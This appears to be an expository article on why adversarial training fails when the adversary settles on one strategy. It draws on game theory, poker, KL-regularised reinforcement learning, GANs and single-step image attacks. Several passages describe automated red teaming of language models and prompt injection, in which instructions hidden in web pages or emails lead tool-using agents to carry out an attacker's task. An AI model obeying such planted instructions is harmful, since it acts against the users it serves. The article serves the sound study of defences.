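# Adversarial training when the adversary settles on one strategy

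## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning system robust by training it against an adversary that tries to make it fail. Papers on language models usually call the adversary the attacker. The system being made robust is the defender. Both sides are trained on the same safety metric, for example the collision rate of a simulated car. For a language model, the metric is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of tasks) in which the adversary makes the defender fail. The adversary is rewarded when the metric rises, and the defender when it falls. Game theorists call a contest zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

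In a simple version from robotics, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-legged walker while a second learning program applied forces to its feet. This adversary's reward was the negative of the walker's, so it scored well only when the walker did badly. The walker trained against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trained against the frozen walker, and they alternated until the process converged.

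With image classifiers, the adversary makes small changes to a picture and the defender must still label it correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames this as a saddle-point problem, with a maximisation (the adversary's) nested inside a minimisation (the defender's). Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, use the same form for agents that act over time:

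min over π of [ max over δ in Δ of J(π, δ) ]

Here π is the defender's policy, or rule for choosing actions, δ is a disturbance from a permitted set Δ, and J is the defender's expected loss. The formula selects the policy with the smallest expected loss under its worst disturbance in Δ. Training uses only the disturbances that the current adversary has learned to produce, and problems arise when these don't include the worst one.

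Schott and colleagues warn that a defender can overfit to a constant adversary, one that never updates, and remain vulnerable to other attacks. Pinto and colleagues gave the same reason for letting their adversary learn. The usual remedy is co-training, in which each side trains against the other's current version. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, did this with two language models, freezing one while the other updated and then swapping. Self-play is the kind of co-training in which one model takes both roles, or an agent plays copies of itself. Co-training of any kind helps only if the adversary switches to a new strategy when the defender adapts.

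An adversary under strong pressure to succeed often seems to find one attack that works and repeat it with small variations. Many papers call this mode collapse, but strategy collapse is a more exact name because the set of strategies in use shrinks. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a defender trained against an attacker with few strategies learns few responses, and that this defender in turn keeps the attacker using the same strategies.

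1. An adversary optimised hard for the defender's failure settles on one or a few strategies.
2. The defender that trains against it learns to counter those strategies and little else.
3. A different opponent then beats the defender easily.

Each link in the claim needs its own evidence. An adversary can settle on one strategy while the defender still learns something general from it. Learning a narrow defense can also be harmless, if the attacks missing from training would have failed anyway.

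### A game with two routes

An attacker picks one of two routes, north or south. A defender guards one of them. The attacker scores 1 if its route is unguarded and 0 otherwise, and the defender wants that score low.

| Attacker's score | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker goes north | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker goes south | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker always goes north. Once the defender learns this, it guards north every time and the attacker scores 0. Guarding north is the defender's best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. If a new attacker goes south while the defender still guards north, the new attacker scores 1 every time.

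Always going north and always guarding north are pure strategies: they take the same action each time. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Let the attacker go north with probability p and the defender guard north with probability q. The attacker gets through when the two choices differ, so its expected score is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If either p or q is 1/2, the other drops out and the attacker scores 1/2. When both are 1/2, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the score of 1/2 is the value of the game. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell of the table one side would do better to switch, so best responses cycle through the four cells.

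Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy beyond the value of the game. If the defender guards north with probability q, the best attacker takes whichever route is guarded less often and scores the larger of q and 1 − q. The defender's exploitability is therefore the distance between q and 1/2. It is 0 for the coin-tosser and 1/2, the maximum in this game, for the defender who always guards north.

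The attacker does not have to collapse completely to cause this. If it goes north 51% of the time, the defender's best response is still to guard north always. This lowers the attacker's score only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the defender now loses every round to an attacker who always goes south. Real training moves in small steps and may stop well short of an exact best response. A defender who guards north 70% of the time would lose 70% of rounds to that same attacker. How far a real defender shifts toward north is an empirical question.

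The game also poses a problem for the feedback that Yu and colleagues describe. A defender who guards only north gives a learning attacker an incentive to go south. If real attackers still stick to one strategy, something other than these payoffs must explain it.

### Two ways to be exploited

"A competitor can exploit it" can mean two things in this setting. The defender exploits the predictable adversary by guarding the one route it uses, and the newcomer then exploits the defender by taking the other route. Only the first is visible during training, and it looks like progress because the attack success rate falls to 0, even though the defender is then as exploitable as it can be.

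Researchers have measured both in poker. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) took seven programs for two-player limit Texas hold'em and computed an approximate best response to each, typically from 5 million observed hands. They then played every response against all seven programs and against an eighth player close to equilibrium. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

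The response built for A60, a weak program, won 2,170 from it but lost to all seven other opponents, by between 305 and 701. A60 beat each of the six responses built for other programs. So a new opponent can beat a response without being strong, as long as it differs from the program the response was built for. The near-equilibrium player won only 93 from A60 but lost to none of the seven programs.

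The result also depends on how much the new opponent differs from the old one. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their equilibrium computation had run, and the response built for S1399 still won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the response built for S1239. All of these responses are computed best responses to frozen opponents, so the results show what narrow optimisation can do to a player, but not how close co-training comes to that extreme.

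### Testing the links one at a time

Collapse can be measured by how evenly the attacker spreads its attacks across different types. Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, with 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles. They compute the entropy of the attacker's distribution over the cells, a standard measure of evenness, and divide it by log 120, the largest possible value. The resulting ratio is 1 when attacks are spread evenly over all the cells, about 0.29 when they are spread evenly over four, and 0 when they all fall in one. The attacker has collapsed if the ratio is below a chosen threshold and a few cells contain most of the attacks.

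That definition ignores whether the attacks work, so a broken attacker repeating one useless sentence would satisfy it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set a stricter test before training began. The attacker had to lose at least a quarter of the original spread among its attacks on the same harmful request, with the whole 95% confidence interval past that threshold, while its success rate rose by at least ten percentage points. All three training runs passed after 12 rounds, with 61 to 63% of the spread remaining. The attacks narrowed as success rose, as the claim predicts, but this narrowing is much milder than settling on one strategy. Tava also measured spread as distance between numerical representations of the texts, so the figure is not a count of strategies.

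An attacker can settle on one strategy even when the defender isn't learning. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that an attacker narrowed its range of attacks against a frozen defender, and did so sooner than against one that kept updating. Researchers can therefore study the attacker's collapse without also training the defender.

Finding out what the defender has learned requires a held-out attack, meaning a kind of attack it did not face in training. To save computation, some developers train image classifiers against an attack that alters the picture in a single step instead of refining the change over many steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the classifier still resisted the single-step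 attack and nothing in the training loop looked wrong. The adversary was limited to one kind of attack by design and had not collapsed into using it, so this case is evidence only about the defender's half of the claim. Without the paper's safeguard, the failure occurred in only half of the training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

The word "easily" also needs care. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. It proposes measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can win. The method is to freeze the player under test and train a fresh opponent against it, which is also practical in large games, where nobody can compute an exact best response. The result is only a lower bound on the player's exploitability,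 because an opponent that fails to win may not have trained long enough.

Attack success rates can mislead in a similar way, because researchers count different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the harmful objectives for which the target model produces a harmful response. Tava reports success on the first attempt and success on at least one of eight attempts, and the second figure is always at least as high as the first. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, study agents that use tools and count the attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

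He and colleagues also come close to testing the whole chain at once. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in web pages, emails or other data that an agent reads. They trained an attacker purely for success, and its attacks concentrated on two templates. They then trained a small language model on those attacks and a set of fixed ones. The model got worse against one unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. But the success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6% for unseen fixed attacks overall, and from 57.5% to 40.0% for a new attacker that searched for weaknesses.

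A 40% success rate is a poor result for a defence, and the rise on one family fits the claim. But on most of the evidence this defender was still safer than the untrained model, possibly in part because its training mix included fixed attacks. A better test would compare it with a defender given the same amount of training on more varied attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose attacker also lost diversity, say only that this may limit the defender's robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

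### What would count against the claim

Collapse is a problem only where some neglected attack would have worked. If a wall blocked the southern route in the two-route example, an attacker who went south would score 0 whatever the defender did. Going north would then be a dominant strategy, meaning that it never does worse than the alternative and sometimes does better, so an attacker who settled on it would be playing correctly. A defender who guarded only north would have an exploitability of 0, because there would be no other way in.

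Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, found a less trivial game in which pure strategies are enough. Their defender is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an input to choose between two labels. The adversary may shift each feature by up to a fixed amount. Some features are so weakly tied to the label that a shift of this size can cancel or reverse their average signal. Balcan and colleagues proved that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which the adversary uses one fixed attack rule and the defender uses one fixed classifier. That classifier is robust and gives the weak features no weight. Alternating best responses may still fail to reach this equilibrium, so the result supports settling on one strategy in principle more than it supports the usual training procedure.

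The claim would also fail if defenders generalised from narrow adversaries. In a version of the example with the southern route reopened, the defender could have a third option, closing a gate before the road forks, which would block both routes. Against an attacker who always goes north, closing the gate and guarding north earn the same reward. Which one the defender learns therefore depends on something other than the payoffs, such as where its training started or which response is simpler to learn. If it learns to close the gate, it will be safe from attacks by either route despite having trained against only one strategy.

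For image classifiers, *Catastrophic Overfitting* calls adversarial training with the slower, many-step attack the most reliable known defence against altered images, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports high resistance to a wide range of attacks. If a single training procedure can produce that resistance, an adversary with one method may not always produce a defender with one answer. However, the intended guarantee covers only an attack model specified in advance, so it does not apply to an opponent who alters the picture in some other way.

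## Why would a fully optimised adversary settle on one strategy?

Consider an attacker facing a defender that has stopped learning. Attack a succeeds with probability r(a), and the attacker chooses it with probability p(a). The attacker's expected reward, summed over all its possible attacks, is

Σ p(a) r(a).

Against a fixed opponent, an attacker who mixes attacks has an expected success rate equal to a weighted average of the individual attacks' success rates. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so always using the most successful attack does at least as well as any mix, and better than a mix that sometimes uses a worse attack. Some pure strategy is therefore always a best response.

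The same holds in the two-route game. If the defender guards north with probability q, the attacker's expected score from going north with probability p is q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p. A sloping line has its highest point at one end, so the attacker should always go north if q is below 1/2 and always south if q is above it. At exactly 1/2 the line is flat, so mixing scores the same as always taking one route. The attacker has a reason to mix only if the defender can learn to counter a predictable attacker, which a frozen defender cannot do.

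The argument applies to one situation at a time. An attacker targeting language models tries many different harmful requests, and if the best attack differs between requests, a fully optimised attacker might look quite varied overall. The argument also depends on each attack being rewarded separately. An attacker rewarded if at least one of eight attempts succeeds would have a reason to vary them, since a defender that has refused an attack once may well refuse it again. If several attacks tie for best, any mixture of them is optimal, including an even one.

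### Adding a penalty for change

Developers seldom train a language model on reward alone, because it could drift into text that scores well but makes no sense. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p0(a) is the starting probability of attack a, the attacker now maximises

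Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p0(a)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This looks as if it should protect variety, and for a large enough β it does.

The best policy has an exact formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σ p(a) − 1) to the objective. Differentiating with respect to p(a) and setting the result to zero gives

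r(a) − β[log(p(a)/p0(a)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Rearranging, log p(a) equals log p0(a) + r(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every attack. Taking exponentials,

p(a) ∝ p0(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Physicists call this distribution the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in reinforcement learning with a uniform starting policy to Ziebart (2010).

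Suppose an attacker starts with ten equally likely attacks. One succeeds 60% of the time and the other nine succeed 50% of the time. The formula gives these optimal policies:

| β | Probability of the best attack | Probability of each other attack | Overall success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 51.1% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| 0.05 | 45.1% | 6.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.02 | 94.3% | 0.6% | 59.4% |
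| 0.01 | 99.96% | 0.005% | 60.0% |

As β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the attacker almost entirely stops using nine of its ten attacks, and its success rate rises by less than eight percentage points. The change is abrupt because the possible gain is small and fixed, while the penalty for concentrating on one attack is proportional to β. Moving from an even spread to the best attack alone raises the success rate from 0.51 to 0.60, a gain of 0.09. The divergence for that move is log 10, or about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 at β = 0.1 and 0.023 at β = 0.01.

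GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs by dividing one probability by the other:

p(a)/p(b) = [p0(a)/p0(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The relative probability of two outputs depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two outputs that started out equally likely more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They conclude that collapse under such settings is the correct solution to the problem as posed, so better optimisation would only produce it more reliably.

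The starting policy also affects which attack the optimal policy uses most. Suppose one attack succeeds ten percentage points more often than another, but the starting policy uses it a tenth as often. The optimal policy uses the two equally often when β is about 0.043 (0.1 / ln 10). If the penalty is stronger than this, it uses the weaker attack more often.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability if the starting policy does. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is very weak when β is small. In the example at β = 0.01, the nine lesser attacks together make up about one attack in 2,450. A defender that trained on 1,000 attacks would more likely than not see none of these nine.

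### Equally good attacks can disappear too

If two attacks succeed equally often, the exponential term in the ratio is 1 and their odds relative to each other stay where they started, at any value of β. So the formula doesn't predict that training will eliminate either of them, though an attack that started out much rarer than the other will remain so.

In practice, training often eliminates one of two equally rewarded strategies anyway. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, at random, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended with the model giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. Unless the starting odds were extreme, these runs collapsed further than the optimal policy would.

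The process of learning may supply the rest. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised learner that follows the exact gradient of its expected reward, with no penalty. An attack's advantage A(a) is its success rate minus the attacker's current average. They prove that the odds between attacks a and b change according to

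d/dt log(p(a)/p(b)) = p(a)A(a) − p(b)A(b).

The push on each attack is its probability multiplied by its advantage, so a common attack gets a larger push than a rare one of the same quality, and sometimes a larger push than a better one. Suppose the attacker's average success rate is 50%. An attack it uses 30% of the time, with a 55% success rate, gets a push of 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. An attack it uses 2% of the time, with a 60% success rate, gets 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The idealised learner would eventually come to favour the better attack, as the average success rate rose and the common attack lost its advantage, but a real run might end or stop sampling the rare attack before then.

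Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call collapse inevitable and describe the winner's lead as growing exponentially. If all attacks succeed equally often, every advantage is zero and the adversary's mix of attacks doesn't change. A leading attack's advantage also shrinks as the adversary uses it more often, so its lead grows more and more slowly.

Their experiments show the effect in a real learner. In one, an agent on a grid could reach either of two goals for the same reward. There were 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other. They trained the agent with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each sample against others in its group, and added a bonus for randomness. The agent found both goals early in training, but ended up going to the one with more paths nearly 100% of the time. If all 42 paths had been equally likely at the start, it would have begun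 by choosing that goal about 83% of the time. An attacker may likewise favour a type of attack because it can be worded in many ways, even if it works no better than the alternatives.

The same equation suggests why an attacker might keep using its favourite attack after it stops working, which the payoffs of the two-route game can't explain. Suppose the defender completely blocks the attack that has 99.96% of the attacker's probability. The other nine still succeed half the time, so the attacker would do much better by switching, but it hardly ever tries them. Leaving the penalty aside, its odds shift toward each alternative about 220 times more slowly than they would if it still used all ten attacks evenly. A defender could therefore train for a long time against an attack that no longer works.

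### When both sides keep switching

If the attacker does switch promptly, a different problem appears. Suppose both sides in the two-route game start on the northern route and then take turns, each choosing its best response to the other's latest move.

| Turn | Who moves | Attacker goes | Defender guards | Attacker's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | North | North | 0 |
| 1 | Attacker | South | North | 1 |
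| 2 | Defender | South | South | 0 |
| 3 | Attacker | North | South | 1 |
| 4 | Defender | North | North | 0 |

After four turns they are back where they started, and the cycle repeats forever. At every turn the attacker uses one strategy and the defender can answer only one. The developer deploys only the final defender, and whenever training stops, that defender guards a single route and has the maximum exploitability of 1/2. Someone who looked only at the attacker's whole history might miss this and think the attacker was varied enough, because that history is an even mixture of north and south, which is the equilibrium strategy.

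Smaller steps don't necessarily help. The game has the same structure as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that alternating gradient updates with a fixed step size fail to converge in that game. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras that players can also cycle under a family of rules that use all past rounds. Such rules can still bring the players' average payoffs to the equilibrium value. Fictitious play, in which each side responds to the other's average past behaviour, also uses past rounds, unlike simple alternation.

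Balcan and colleagues list several classes of games in which alternating best responses reach an equilibrium instead of cycling. These include potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own position. A zero-sum contest like the two-route game has no such quantity, because one side's improvement is the other's loss.

### A fixed strategy that gives a robust defender

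The cycle can occur whether or not a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The two-route game has none, but Balcan and colleagues found the same behaviour in their linear-classifier game, which has one.

Each example in the game has a label y, either +1 or −1, and a list of features. Feature i averages μᵢ when the label is +1 and −μᵢ when it is −1, and the features are independent given the label. The classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the features, and the adversary can shift each feature by up to ε in either direction. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| is greater than ε, because its average then keeps the right sign whatever the adversary does. Otherwise it is non-robust. Many non-robust features together can still predict the label very accurately on unaltered data, so a classifier comes to rely on them.

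The adversary's best response is to move every feature by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score for the correct label, given the sign of the feature's weight. Consider examples with label +1 and a non-robust feature with μ = 0.01, where ε = 0.02.

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, since its average is +0.01.
2. The adversary subtracts 0.02, which moves the average to −0.01.
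3. The defender retrains on the shifted data, where the feature points the other way, and gives it a negative weight.
4. The adversary now adds 0.02 to the original value, so the average becomes +0.03 and the defender returns to a positive weight.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature is never positive twice in a row or negative twice in a row. A weight could still stop alternating by reaching zero and staying there. They also prove that this doesn't happen to the classifier as a whole if there are enough non-robust features, ε is more than twice the average of each, and the defender's loss penalises large weights strongly enough. Under those conditions the weights never converge.

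At equilibrium, the adversary still shifts the robust features by the full ε, but it shifts each non-robust feature by only μᵢ, so that the feature's average becomes zero for both labels. The feature is then useless to the classifier, which gives it a weight of zero. Once the weight is zero, the adversary gains nothing by shifting the feature differently, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Every equilibrium of the game has this classifier, although the adversary's strategy can differ.

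Alternating best responses don't reach this solution because the adversary shifts the feature too far. The full shift does the most damage to the current classifier, but it makes the feature informative again in the opposite direction, so the next classifier learns to use it. A smaller shift would teach the defender to ignore the feature, but an adversary rewarded only for immediate damage won't choose it.

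Balcan and colleagues then kept the same game but changed the training procedure. They wrote the adversary's best shift as a function of the classifier's weights and substituted it into the defender's loss, so the loss accounted for how the adversary would respond to any change in the weights. They proved that this method gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero.

To test it, they made artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under the worst permitted shift. The modified procedure scored 70% on both, the highest accuracy possible using only the robust feature. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, with a fairly large permitted shift, the modified procedure reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared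 with about 20% for alternating training.

Another test varied how completely the defender adapts in each round. On the handwritten digits, the two procedures were about equally robust when the defender took one gradient step per round. With two steps, alternation's accuracy under attack was about ten points lower than with one, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. So the damage came from letting the defender fit each attack closely before the adversary could respond. Developers of image classifiers usually compute fresh attacks for every small update, which is closer to the single-step case and may be part of why their training works better than the theorem would suggest. The modified procedure also requires an exact formula for the worst attack, which linear classifiers have and neural networks generally don't.

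In this game, the adversary's equilibrium strategy is a single fixed rule, and the defender paired with it is robust. An adversary's collapse to one strategy therefore doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. Alternation left the defender exposed even though a fixed attack existed that would have made the defender safe.

### The same problem in image generation

Researchers met both collapse and cycling years earlier in generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which learn to produce images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. The generator trains to fool the discriminator, so it corresponds to the adversary and the discriminator to the defender. At equilibrium, the generator's images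 have the same distribution as the real ones, so they must be varied if the real ones are, and the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a probability of 1/2.

The generator gains nothing from variety when the discriminator is fixed. Metz and colleagues explain that its best response is to produce only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Each ordinary update is a partial step toward that image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator, because the generator might then map many random inputs to the same output.

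When the discriminator does catch up, it learns to reject the favoured output and the generator moves to another. Metz and colleagues showed this with artificial data, using eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. Under standard training, the generator moved around the circle from cluster to cluster, covering only one at a time. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes such complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, for instance when a generator's images share the same colours or show the same dog from different angles.

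Metz and colleagues addressed this by simulating several further discriminator updates before each generator update and computing the generator's gradient through them. The gradient therefore reflected how the discriminator would learn to reject any output the generator produced too often. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly covered all eight clusters.

In the two-route game, looking ahead gives the attacker a positive reason to mix. Suppose the attacker goes north with probability p and knows that the defender will respond by guarding whichever route the attacker uses more. The attacker's expected score is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is no longer a straight line in p and is highest at p = 1/2.

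Lookahead was a less complete fix on a harder test, in which the data contained 1,000 distinct combinations of three digits. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ten simulated steps raised the average number of combinations covered from about 31 to 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the average rose from 628 to 817. The generator covered more combinations with the larger discriminator and no lookahead than with the smaller one and ten steps, so the discriminator's size mattered at least as much as lookahead.

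The original discriminator needs only one boundary between real and generated images, so a generator can succeed by moving all its outputs just across that boundary at one place. In the more recent *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) changed the reward by using a loss that scores each generated image against a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real image. They added two penalties that stop the discriminator's output from changing too steeply. On another 1,000-way test with stacked digits, their generator covered all 1,000 combinations, while the original loss with the same two penalties covered 693. When they removed one of the penalties, training broke down under either loss, so the new loss also needed stable training to cover the data.

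That remedy relies on a collection of real images, which can be used to detect what the generator has left out. An attacker trained only to make a defender fail has no comparable collection of attacks. Its reward depends on whether the attacks it tries work, so attacks it never tries don't affect the reward.

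## Does a defender trained against one adversary withstand a different one?

Training against a narrow adversary does harm only if the defender learns a narrow defence. Image classifiers are convenient for testing this because researchers can specify the training attack exactly and then try other attacks on the trained classifier. In many of these experiments, the adversary is a simple formula, narrow by design.

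### An attack that takes one step

Suppose an adversary may change each pixel value in an image x by at most ε. A common limit is 8/255, or 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The adversary computes the gradient g of the classifier's loss, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i rises. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

If this approximation were exact, the most damaging change would move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient:

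δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ).

The loss would then rise by ε Σ|gᵢ|. This attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, and it needs one gradient computation per image. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling any value that has gone past ε back to the limit. PGD usually finds more damaging changes, but every extra step requires another gradient computation for each training image.

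### Weakening the attack instead of resisting it

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a classifier can reach a low loss against the single-step attack in two ways. It can become robust to every permitted change, or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there no longer points toward the damaging changes. They call the second solution a degenerate minimum.

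Along a line through an image, the loss might be highest at +ε. If training puts a small dent in the curve at the image, so that the loss there rises toward −ε, a single-step attack moves to −ε and does no damage. The peak at +ε remains, and an adversary that searches beyond the local slope can still find it.

They looked for this in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The training attack was a version of the single-step method that pushes an image toward the class with the lowest predicted probability.

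| Attack | Error rate, undefended network | Error rate, trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step (the training attack) | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst attack transferred from other networks | 51.2% | 40.8% |
| Small random step, then a single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained network made hardly more errors against its training attack than on unaltered photographs. Transferred attacks, which were computed on other networks without any knowledge of this one's internals, did more damage to it than the single-step attack did with full access. On the undefended network, the attack with full access did more damage, as one would expect. The random step in the last row requires no extra gradient computation. It moves the image out of the distorted part of the loss surface before the adversary computes the gradient, which was enough to bring back most of the errors.

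Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether the attack itself had become weaker. The single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could find on the undefended network, and about 7% on the trained network. Images altered to fool the trained network were also easier for other networks to classify correctly. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the images made using the undefended Inception v3.

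An FGSM adversary computes its attack from the defender's own gradient, so training can change the attack as well as the defender's response to it. The attack can therefore become weaker without the defender having learned any defence. In the two-route game, the defender can only respond to the attacker's choice.

Adding a random step to the training attack didn't fix the problem. A handwritten-digit classifier trained against this version was over 90% accurate on images altered by the same attack, but only 18.0% accurate on images altered by PGD with 20 steps.

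Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy, ensemble adversarial training, which adds altered images computed on other, already trained networks. The defender can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradient. With two such networks, the error rate under the worst transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. Adding a third lowered it only to 33.4%, and they concluded that most of the benefit came from computing attacks on networks separate from the defender, and that using a variety of networks added little. The resulting defenders were about as vulnerable as before to an adversary with full access who took a random step first.

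### Catastrophic overfitting

Results like these gave single-step training a poor reputation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it often works with a small change, in which the adversary takes its single step from a random point within the permitted range. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

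| Training attack | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step of 8/255 from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two classifiers that failed completely had trained on changes of essentially one size, which helps to explain the pattern. A step of 8/255 from the original image moves every value to one edge of its range, unless the gradient for that value is exactly zero. A step of 16/255 is as wide as the whole range, so it also ends at an edge, whatever the random start. With a step of 8/255 from a random start, about half of the values end at the edge and the rest are spread between zero and the edge.

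Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a reasonably robust classifier loses all its accuracy under PGD while still doing well against FGSM. They suspected that the training images lacked variety. When they ran PGD against a collapsed classifier, the changes it found tended to lie between zero and the maximum allowed, a range that training had not covered. Stopping training as soon as accuracy fell in a quick five-step PGD check preserved 38.86% accuracy for the classifier in the table's first row.

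The random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a classifier with a random start and compared its most robust version with its final one. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 54.69% to 80.80%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 34.31% to 76.62%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 26.01% to 0.00%, which a developer who tracked only the first two measures would have missed.

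Zhao and colleagues compare the collapsed classifier to one with a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. On their account, the training attack leaves a pattern that reveals the image's true class, and the classifier learns to use it. PGD produces different patterns, so the shortcut stops working. Further training on unaltered images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return.

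A classifier can even overfit to the size of the change. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed classifier that had been trained against changes of 8/255. They moved images by other distances along the FGSM direction. Accuracy was still high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, a quarter of the training size. Their remedy draws the step for each pixel value at random, up to a maximum that shrinks when the loss becomes more curved. They report that this prevented the collapse on every dataset they tried, with the same settings for all of them. This supports Wong and colleagues' suspicion about variety, at least for variety in the size of the changes.

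### Why the training loss gives no warning

Training against a one-step adversary can produce either a robust classifier or a fragile one, and the training loss is nearly the same for both. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracks how robustness collapses by saving the network's weights every 100 batches. In one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout.

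This made it possible to compare a robust network with a collapsed one from the same training run. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69 to 77% of its value. As with the gate in the two-route game, training against this attack did little to favor the more robust solution.

Warning signs appear just before the collapse, but only frequent checks will catch them. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the attack begins to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient that the attack uses with the gradient at the altered image, which training computes anyway. In one run, these gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before a visible gap opened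 between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD. However, checking with a weak attack can be worse than not checking at all. In the run that *Catastrophic Overfitting* tracks, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while the ten-step version was defeating the classifier.

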